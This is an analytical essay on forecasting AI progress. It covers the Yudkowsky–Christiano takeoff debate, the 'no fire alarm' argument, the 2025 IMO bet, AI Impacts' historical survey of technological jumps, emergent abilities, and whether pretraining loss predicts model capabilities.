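Language models have so far developed more as Christiano's reply suggests. They could write, translate and program badly before they could do these things well. Yudkowsky called the generality of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, weirdly shallow and thought a deeper kind remained to be found. The success of later models doesn't rule this out, but human evolution is a single case. It shows that abilities can widen very suddenly, but not whether today's methods lead to such a point or when they would reach it. The debate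 persuaded Scott Alexander that the analogy deserves little weight.

### Which height is dangerous?

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, considers the case where AI progress follows a straight line on some graph. Its page *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* accepts that extending a line that has been steady for many years often works for another year or two. But it is hard to know what a model at a given point on the line will be able to do. Someone might correctly forecast a model's perplexity, for example, without knowing how well it would play chess. Nobody knows at what perplexity a model would be able to kill everyone, either, so developers can only find out by building it.

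Yudkowsky found a new example in the pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The data fit this complaint well. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI had developed reasoning models, which were far more capable, but the loss curve barely reflected this improvement.

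But this is partly because pretraining loss leaves out the later training behind most of those gains. Some predictions of other measures have been good, such as the survey forecast for FrontierMath in 2025. But predicting a test score is easier than predicting when AI could take over a company or a country.

In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that there was a meaningful measure of AI progress to plot over time. Christiano suggested several, such as how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task is falling, or how much the quality of AI's work improves when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

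Christiano also proposed interpreting points on a trend line by comparing AI with people. In each kind of work, AI should at some point contribute about as much as humans do. Forecasters could then ask how long AI takes to become twice as useful, which he guessed would be about a year. Coding uplift, the AI Futures Project's preferred measure, works similarly, because an uplift of 2 has a practical meaning that a loss of 0.5 doesn't. But coding uplift can't show when an AI could completely deceive its operators, the kind of threshold that worries Yudkowsky most.

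### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that even if warning signs appear, people won't agree on what they mean. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care.

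Yudkowsky thinks each student tried to seem calm while checking whether the others were worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but when it sounds, everyone knows at once that they can leave without looking foolish. He expects AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but none that will let everyone act on them without fear of looking foolish.

His first reason is that even leading experts fail to see breakthroughs coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Fermi had changed his mind by the last few months before the reaction, but by then he knew things almost nobody else did. When a breakthrough happens depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone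 else will tend to expect it too late.

Researchers also judge the future by how hard their work feels today. Yudkowsky estimated that in 2017, one computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole field could barely do about five years earlier. Work at the frontier still felt difficult, because researchers there always work on whatever is newly possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. Most of them had agreed that artificial general intelligence was very far off. After a silence, two of them answered. One chose a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score had been 50% to 60%, and researchers reached about 70% within months. The prediction had not yet failed when Yudkowsky wrote about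 the exchange, but he took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence about the distant future didn't come from any model of progress.

Yudkowsky adds that the first impressive achievements will tend to be misleading, because if people don't know how hard various tasks are, AI will first succeed at the ones whose difficulty they most overestimated. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, that was largely evidence that chess was easier than people had thought. Sceptics can say the same about any later success, sometimes correctly.

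In a discussion of the essay, one reader compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 just before the roll that comes up 1. A sensible forecaster can therefore expect the event to be far off until it happens.

The comparison works if every breakthrough leaves researchers as unsure as before about how many remain, as Yudkowsky expected. But AI forecasts have changed, unlike the forecast for the die. Cotra and Kokotajlo's group have both moved their predicted dates earlier. The new dates may be wrong, but these forecasters treated recent progress as bringing the event closer.

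It has also become much more acceptable to say that advanced AI is near, and many people who work in the field now say so. The essay allowed for a change like this shortly before the end, so whether it counts against Yudkowsky depends on how near the end is. He has been right so far on his more important claim, that people would keep disputing what the signs meant.

Another reader suggested that people respond to fire alarms partly because they practised as children. If so, governments could choose a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone and rehearse what to do when it arrives. This would not locate the real threshold, but it could help with the reluctance to act first that the smoke experiment shows.

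### The olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a question they disagreed on that would be settled before AI transformed the world. This was hard because both expected recent trends to continue in the short term. They eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems and about 8% of them win gold.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

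AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano accepted that he had lost. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 of 42 points. The contest's own graders marked its answers. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model solved the same five problems and that prediction markets had thought gold unlikely that year. Both models failed on problem six.

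Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result is worth one bit of evidence:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If this were the only evidence and both forecasts came directly from their broader views, someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If AI had failed, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

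In practice the result should count for less. Christiano had said in advance that they would learn little from it about their deeper disagreement. AI theorem proving had little economic value and hardly any trend to extend, and few people had invested in it, so his argument about crowded and profitable fields didn't apply. Neither of them had studied the question for long. Even so, he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

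He misjudged the difficulty of the problems more than he misjudged how AI improves. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he wrote that he had at first thought gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. He became less sceptical within the week, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He attributed the mistake to a tendency to overestimate how hard the tasks in one's own field are, which fits the argument of the fire alarm essay. He added that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

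The scores don't show an obvious threshold. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, although they needed up to three days and experts had to translate the problems. The 35 points followed in 2025, and in July 2026 models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu achieved the first perfect scores, as reported in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Even the gold may have been partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With slightly different problems, the same models could have missed gold.

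### What to do without a warning

If no clear warning will come, waiting for one is a bad plan. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers knew aliens would land in 30 years, people would start preparing at once. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to start work immediately on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.

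He recommends that those who plan to do this later spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they can for aligning AI, do some useful work on it and publish it, even if it clearly isn't good enough. This makes it harder to keep postponing. He also suggests that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone shared their estimate of when AI will arrive and agreed on what to do about it. If they would then feel comfortable acting, their real worry is about standing out.

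Yudkowsky doesn't expect a dramatic event to make institutions competent, either. He argues that if a country protects bank accounts with nine-digit numbers that people can't keep secret, it won't suddenly adopt good security after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. A government that handles AI badly now will probably mishandle the next warning too.

The expected speed of takeoff affects which preparations are worthwhile. As Astral Codex Ten explains, a sudden takeoff would leave no time to test safety methods on slightly weaker systems, so researchers would need to have the methods ready in advance. In a gradual takeoff, it would make more sense to strengthen the ability of governments and companies to respond to problems as they appear.

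In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. This fits their view of thresholds, because people who can't tell which step is fatal can be sure of avoiding it only by stopping early. But the same uncertainty means that a government could halt development many years too soon, give up large benefits, and have no clear sign of when it was safe to start again.

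## How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued largely from individual inventions, such as the aeroplane and Bitcoin, and either side can always find another example. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts instead tried to count the cases where a technology had suddenly moved far ahead of its earlier trend. Forecasters could then start from how often such jumps had happened before considering anything special about AI.

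### How AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Many came from readers who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or responded to a bounty, and some came from searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. The researchers then chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and that they could find data for. They left out measures that were contrived or that nobody cares about.

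For each new record, a researcher decided what the earlier trend had been, nearly always a straight line or an exponential, and calculated:

size of jump = (progress since the last record / earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600, and reached 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the measure jumped 95 years ahead of its trend. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms.

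A researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear departure from the earlier trend. If the data are sparse or noisy, a new point can land far above the best-fitting line without being much of a surprise. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, gives the results for 38 trends in about 21 areas:

| | More than 10 years | More than 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
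| Jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 |
| Jumps that clearly departed from the trend | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one clear jump | 16 | 12 |

One invention can move several measures at once, so only ten events were behind the 14 clear jumps of more than a century.

### A cable, a missile and a bomb

One of the ten was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858. Before it, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The cable could carry 98 words in 16 hours. For a short message, AI Impacts estimates that the jump in speed equaled 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. A message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, and the cable stopped working after about a month.

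Another jump came with the first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, in 1957. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out extremely fast. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, and the previous record for carrying a weapon across was 288 knots. Rockets had been improving for years, but their speed didn't count on this measure until they had the range to cross, and then the record jumped by about 500 years of progress. The jump from the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, had a similar cause. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was only about as fast as an ocean liner, but aeroplanes had 16 years to get faster before one could cross the Atlantic non-stop.

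Grace thinks that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the missile jump. If so, a smooth trend in one measure can be used to predict a jump in another, which is encouraging for people who want to name thresholds in advance. But the forecaster would also have needed to know how fast a missile must go to cross an ocean. Forecasters can calculate that speed from physics, but they have no equivalent number for most of the AI thresholds in the previous two sections.

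Nuclear weapons caused a bigger jump. Over about a thousand years, the energy in a kilogram of explosive had risen from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times that of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and at more than 3,000 years with other ways of drawing the earlier trend. AI Impacts attributes the jump to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than to the chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material and which people often credit. Money also helped. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

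### Penicillin

AI Impacts found no jump in progress from some of the most famous inventions. It expected penicillin's effect to show up in American syphilis figures, since treating syphilis was one of the drug's main uses. But *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* found no sudden drop equal to more than ten years of progress, either in deaths between 1916 and 2015 or in cases between 1941 and 2008.

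Syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. Doctors already had an effective drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", and Grace found that penicillin worked hardly any better among patients who took the drug they were prescribed. Penicillin was much less unpleasant, so more patients probably took it. AI Impacts checked the effectiveness and full cost of treatment only briefly, so one of those may have jumped.

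The survey included two measures of AI, and neither jumped by as much as ten years. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in recognising images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. The 2007 jump in chess was about five years, which was also too small to count.

### From the survey to AI

AI Impacts describes the base rate of large jumps across all technologies as "extremely low". It then considers arguments that AI might be different. One is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, so whoever finds it would make most of the progress at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps have still been rare. Another argument is that a developer could copy the first human-level AI onto a huge number of computers almost immediately. AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software, and that each copy usually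 replaces a program that was only slightly worse.

AI Impacts first published this assessment in February 2018, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. With the full results, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

The base rate of large jumps looks lower when measured per year than as a share of all progress. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year, or about 1% per decade, of a clear jump of more than a century's progress, but around 14% of all progress came in such jumps. The yearly figure is the natural starting point for estimating whether AI will jump next year. The 14% figure, which isn't extremely low, is more relevant to whether AI will pass a particular level, such as human performance, during a jump.

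Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites AI Impacts' work to support its assumption that AI's general abilities will improve smoothly. It also explains why jumps should be rare in a field where thousands of researchers work on different parts of the problem. If every part is necessary, a breakthrough in one leaves progress limited by the others. If the parts can substitute for one another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so no single success changes it much.

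Some historical cases fit this explanation. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests that its builders mainly wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and that nobody had thought such a gun worth building before. But AI Impacts did not compare trends by how much effort went into them, and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question. The survey therefore only weakly supports the part of DeepMind's argument that matters most for AI.

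DeepMind also assumes only that progress is smooth relative to inputs such as research effort, while AI Impacts measured jumps against calendar time. Calendar time is what matters to a government that needs time to write new rules.

### Selection, fitting and choice of measure

AI Impacts found a clear jump of more than a century in 32% of its trends, but it treats this figure as a loose upper bound because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list not compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere read about them, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 12 had made big jumps. If a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, the rate is four in 50, or 8%.

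That assumption seems reasonable. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already investigated eight of the 50 and confirmed big jumps in three. Sempere had marked nearly all of these eight as plausible big jumps. So a technology chosen without regard to jumps may be about a quarter as likely to have had a large one as the trends AI Impacts studied. Sempere raised the estimate for AI to about 30%, partly because GPT-3 might have been a jump, but admitted having no principled method for doing so.

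Choosing which curve to fit also takes judgement. The SS Great Eastern, a 19th-century passenger ship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. This put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on British warships. But warship growth had been faster than exponential, and closer to a hyperbola. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early, and all 11 jumps in warship tonnage disappear.

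However, the hyperbola gives little support for extending accelerating trends. It implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but on many measures nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

Whether a technology appears to have jumped ahead can also depend on the measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar. In 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The telegraph was a huge jump in the speed of short messages, but the amount of information people could send, multiplied by the distance, rose smoothly from 1840 to 2015.

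Sixteen of the trends AI Impacts studied tracked a feature that wasn't a product's main purpose, such as a ship's size, and 11 of these jumped more than a century ahead of the trend at some point. None of the six trends that roughly tracked how well a product did its job had a jump that large. If this pattern holds for AI, its overall usefulness is less likely to jump than some narrower ability, though six trends is a small sample.

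A jump in a narrow ability could still be dangerous. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one reader argued that a jump in any strategically important ability matters, and that GPT-3 could have stayed on trend in perplexity while jumping in reasoning or writing code. If ten important abilities each had an independent 10% chance of a large jump, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. AI's abilities tend to improve together, so the actual chance would be lower, though still above 10%.

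### Ten years is a long time in AI

A bigger problem with applying the AI Impacts survey to AI is that it measured jumps in years of progress and counted only those of at least ten years. Ten years of progress in the height of buildings might be a few storeys. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, which would turn a five-hour horizon into more than 350 years of full-time work.

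A three-year jump in a single release would take the horizon from five hours to 177, which is more than a working month. Officials would certainly notice, and they would lose all the time they had expected to have to prepare. The survey counted only jumps more than three times as large, so its low base rate is almost no help in estimating how often to expect one of this size.

Another reader of Sempere's post made a similar calculation about spending. When large AI projects cost around $100 million, a secret $1 trillion project would have been 10,000 times as big. Because spending on computing power was growing so fast, that project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. The reader took this as evidence that a large jump was unlikely, but it is equally good evidence that an enormous change can happen within four years.

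A third reader asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. Progress may look smooth to specialists, who follow records that nobody else does, and still shock everyone else.

### Is AI in the same class as ships and explosives?

A base rate is useful only if the new case resembles the old ones. DeepMind's paper concedes that its argument might not apply after a large enough paradigm shift, which could bring new problems for researchers and a very different rate of progress. Nuclear weapons and the superconductors behind one of the ten large jumps both followed surprises in basic science. Yudkowsky expects AI with a deeper kind of generality than today's language models have, so he has little reason to be reassured by the history of technologies such as bridges and cotton gins.

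The comparison with other well-funded technologies seems fair for models that developers improve mainly by scaling up and refining known methods. It is weaker for AI that does its own research, because none of the technologies in the survey designed its successor. Sempere notes that the historical rates might apply only while humans do the research. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world. That is a reason for scepticism, but estimates of the returns to AI research are more direct evidence.

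### Changes of slope

The survey's least reassuring finding for extrapolation is how often the rate of progress changed. Grace noticed sharp changes in 15 of the 38 trends, more than the 12 that had a clear jump equal to over a century of progress at the earlier rate. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. In Western Europe, the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the invention of printing.

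In 14 of those 15 trends, the slope changed at the same time as a jump. Grace suggests that someone who sees a jump should therefore expect further fast progress, but describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

The way AI Impacts measured jumps may explain part of the overlap. It generally compared new records with the old trend until the third point of a new, faster one. Suppose a measure rises by one unit a year, then starts rising by ten, and the next record comes five years later. The 50 units of progress would count as a jump of 45 years, even though progress was steady at the new rate. Something like this may have happened with the pyramids. The height of the tallest structures rose from five metres to 13 over seven thousand years, then reached 146.5 metres in about a century. Grace regards the first pyramid, a large jump by AI Impacts' measure, as just the start of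 a change in the growth rate.

The 15 cases can't show how likely the slope of AI progress is to change in a given year, because AI Impacts chose the trends for their jumps and Grace identified the changes of slope at a glance. But the cases do show that sharp changes of pace are not unusual in technology, so a forecaster who rules out a jump in AI still has to allow for a change of slope like the one in the ECI in 2024.

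## Can a smooth measure tell us which abilities come next?

Even if AI progress follows a straight line, forecasters still have to work out what a model further along the line will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, suggested that this would be very hard. It collected abilities that large models had and small models lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the small models' scores.

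One of the tests was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. The smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong, but accuracy rose sharply at around 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). If dangerous abilities appear this suddenly, testing today's models will give little warning about the next ones.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities showed up under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the right option above every wrong one. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured how far GPT-3's arithmetic answers were from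 the correct ones, performance improved steadily with model size. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

Short tests add to the problem. A model that gets one question in 200 right has a 61% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, which would make it look as if it had no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues tested smaller versions of GPT-3 on more questions and found that they could do some of the arithmetic after all.

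### When only the whole task counts

The effect of all-or-nothing scoring is easy to calculate. If a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, then:

P(whole task) = p^n

| Accuracy on each step | Success on a ten-step task | Steps the model can complete half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 11% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 14 |
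| 99% | 90% | 69 |

Suppose a model's error rate on each step starts at 20% and halves every year. Its success rate on a 100-step task stays below 1% for the first two years, then reaches 8% after three years, 28% after four and 53% after five. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would see almost no progress for two years and then a rapid rise, even though the error rate per step halved every year.

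The scoring critique doesn't rule out thresholds, because users may need the whole task done. A program with one wrong line, for example, may not run. The model's effects can therefore have a real threshold even if its accuracy on each step rises smoothly. Partial credit makes that threshold easier to predict. A tester who sees that a model gets 90% of steps right can work out that it will soon do ten-step tasks reliably, even though it still fails most of them.

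However, the tester has to know what the steps are, and nobody has a reliable list of the steps in running a research programme or taking over a company. The formula also assumes that all the steps are equally hard, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. If a model with 90% accuracy learns to catch and fix half its mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 95%, and its success on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 60%. A tester who had measured only its first attempts at each step would miss this improvement.

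### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, can fall steadily while the model's test scores stay near zero, so it can reveal improvement before the scores do. But predicting a score from loss is difficult, even for a multiple-choice test.

Loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the right answer, while the score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. If three wrong options get 20% each, the model chooses correctly. If one wrong option gets 50%, the model chooses incorrectly, although its loss is the same. To forecast the score, a researcher therefore also has to forecast how a larger model will divide probability among the wrong options.

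Researchers can still forecast accuracy quite well on some tests. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) trained a set of small models with about 1% of the computing power used for the two larger models they wanted to predict. They used the small models to estimate how loss on each test falls as models and training data grow, and then how accuracy rises as that loss falls. On four multiple-choice tests, their forecasts for both larger models were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points.

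Such success may be the exception. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data on how test scores change with scale and found a predictable pattern only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern.

Both papers are also about existing tests. A forecaster can use the papers' findings to estimate a score in advance, but not to discover an ability that nobody has thought to test.

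### How much progress does loss miss?

A broader question is how well loss predicts overall capability. In November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested this on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured how well each one's base model, the version before later training, predicted text written after all of them had been trained, and fitted:

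ECI = a − b × loss + c × release date

The last term matters most for forecasting. If loss alone determined ECI, models with the same loss would have the same ECI whenever they came out, and c would be zero. Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period. At a given loss, ECI therefore rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%).

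The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in ECI, which is a lot for such a simple formula. But Ivanov fitted it to the same 19 models it describes, so the 90% doesn't show how well it would predict a new one. The formula also predicts only an average over many tests, not any particular ability.

The estimate of c implies that any label describing what models can do at a given loss will go out of date. If developers establish what models with a certain loss can do, a new model with the same loss two years later would be about 14 ECI points more capable, which is roughly a year of progress at the recent frontier rate. This also weakens any limit on AI development that relies on loss alone.

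Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies' models, especially if those companies could no longer reduce loss and were putting all their effort into later training instead.

### Pachocki's window

Pachocki, whose company has much more data than Ivanov, used OpenAI's losses to make a bolder prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity, or loss, uses the natural logarithm, so e^(−loss) gives the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean). The losses in this table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026):

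| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, which Pachocki doesn't name |

You can't tell from a typical probability of 47% that a model will start making mathematical discoveries. OpenAI learned what a model with a loss of 0.76 could do by building one. Pachocki expects something comparably important between 0.68 and 0.70, presumably because earlier falls in loss brought important abilities, but the curve doesn't show whether the next ones will be in biology, persuasion or anything else.

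The curve is more useful for estimating when losses will reach the window. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's losses have fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026. At that pace, it would take five to six months to get from 0.76 to the window. At the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, it would take about three years. A forecaster who knows which slope to use can give a fairly good date but still have no idea which abilities to prepare for.

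Pachocki's prediction is also hard to prove wrong. AI companies announce impressive new abilities every few months, so there will almost certainly be some by the time a model reaches 0.68. A better test would be for OpenAI to list, before training the model, the tasks it expects the model to do and the tasks it expects the model to fail. If the list turned out to be right, Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss would be much weaker.

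Losses can be hard to compare between models because they depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model gives a word a 25% chance and the tokenizer treats the word as one token, the loss is 1.39. If the tokenizer splits the word into two tokens and the model gives each a 50% chance, the average loss per token is 0.69, although the model has predicted the word equally well.

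OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out code to test on. One critic suggested that recent models might look better because companies now train them on more code. Ivanov found that using web text instead of code hardly changed the results, at least for open-weight models, which eases this concern somewhat.

Loss can even be very misleading in principle. Ivanov's example is a model that never writes the letter Z because it always gives Z a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text would make the model's loss infinite, however capable it was at everything else.

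### Same loss, different abilities

Anthropic's reply in December 2026 included direct evidence of how much loss can miss. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, and that it can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan found several OpenAI models with similar losses and very different scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The public scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* show the same pattern:

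| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI | Epoch AI's ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | 128 to 130, depending on the version |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | 137 |

OpenAI gave o1 and o3 much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four models but did not get this later reinforcement learning, and it scored well below o3. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

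The gap grows over longer periods. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, but they score 126 and 152 on Epoch AI's index. A forecaster who knew OpenAI's loss curve exactly, and nothing else, would have expected GPT-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-4.

Loss predicts the ECI much better among models that have had similar later training. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 all answer without reasoning at length first, and among them a lower loss always goes with a higher ECI. But the same drop in loss doesn't always bring the same rise in ECI. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 and the ECI rose by about seven points. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, loss fell by about 0.03 and the ECI rose by 11. Some of the difference could be measurement error, because GPT-4's ECI range runs from 115 to 133.

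Comparing GPT-4o with o3 also suggests that Ivanov's estimate is too low for periods when companies discover a new way to train models. o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o and was 22 points better on Anthropic's scale. That is about 24 points a year at constant loss, more than three times Ivanov's figure. Ivanov studied only reasoning models, so the estimate excludes the gain from inventing them.

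Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A model with a very low loss will probably be good at many things, but a model with a higher loss might still be better if its developer has trained it well afterwards. An early warning needs an upper bound, because officials would like to know, for example, that no model with a loss above 0.80 could help someone make a biological weapon.

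Measuring the finished model avoids the problem but gives less warning, because the developer can measure loss during pretraining, months before it knows how the model will score after reinforcement learning. Predicting the finished model requires one trend for pretraining and another for reinforcement learning, and the second is much less regular, as the jump from GPT-4o to o1 showed.

### From benchmarks to work inside companies

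A forecaster can avoid these problems by extending the time horizon, which measures finished models on realistic tasks. Naam argues that even this gives a badly misleading picture of what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI completes tasks that their own staff give it. Naam used these data to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, and compared it with the length that the models' ECI scores would imply on METR's scale.

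This comparison gave the 33-fold gap for OpenAI and the 41-fold gap for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, by factors of 111 and 114. The benchmark extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the central estimate of the real horizon for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about nine minutes).

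Naam's figure of twelve minutes is for tasks that AI completes four times out of five. The automated research intern that OpenAI announced can do some tasks lasting a few days. Much of the difference comes from what counts as success, because the intern works under human direction and doesn't have to be reliable.

The required success rate greatly affects the measured time horizon. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. If METR's S-curve passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours, about 11 times the 80% horizon.

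The curve is so flat that small differences in success rate become very large differences in task length, which is why Mertens and colleagues preferred to track success rates. On the same curve, a task 33 times longer than the 80% horizon has a success rate of about 35%. Naam's comparison therefore means, roughly, that AI succeeds about a third of the time inside OpenAI on tasks of a length where the benchmark implies it should succeed 80% of the time. This is only a rough calculation from two points, but it suggests that the models are less reliable than the benchmark implies, not that they are useless beyond 12 minutes.

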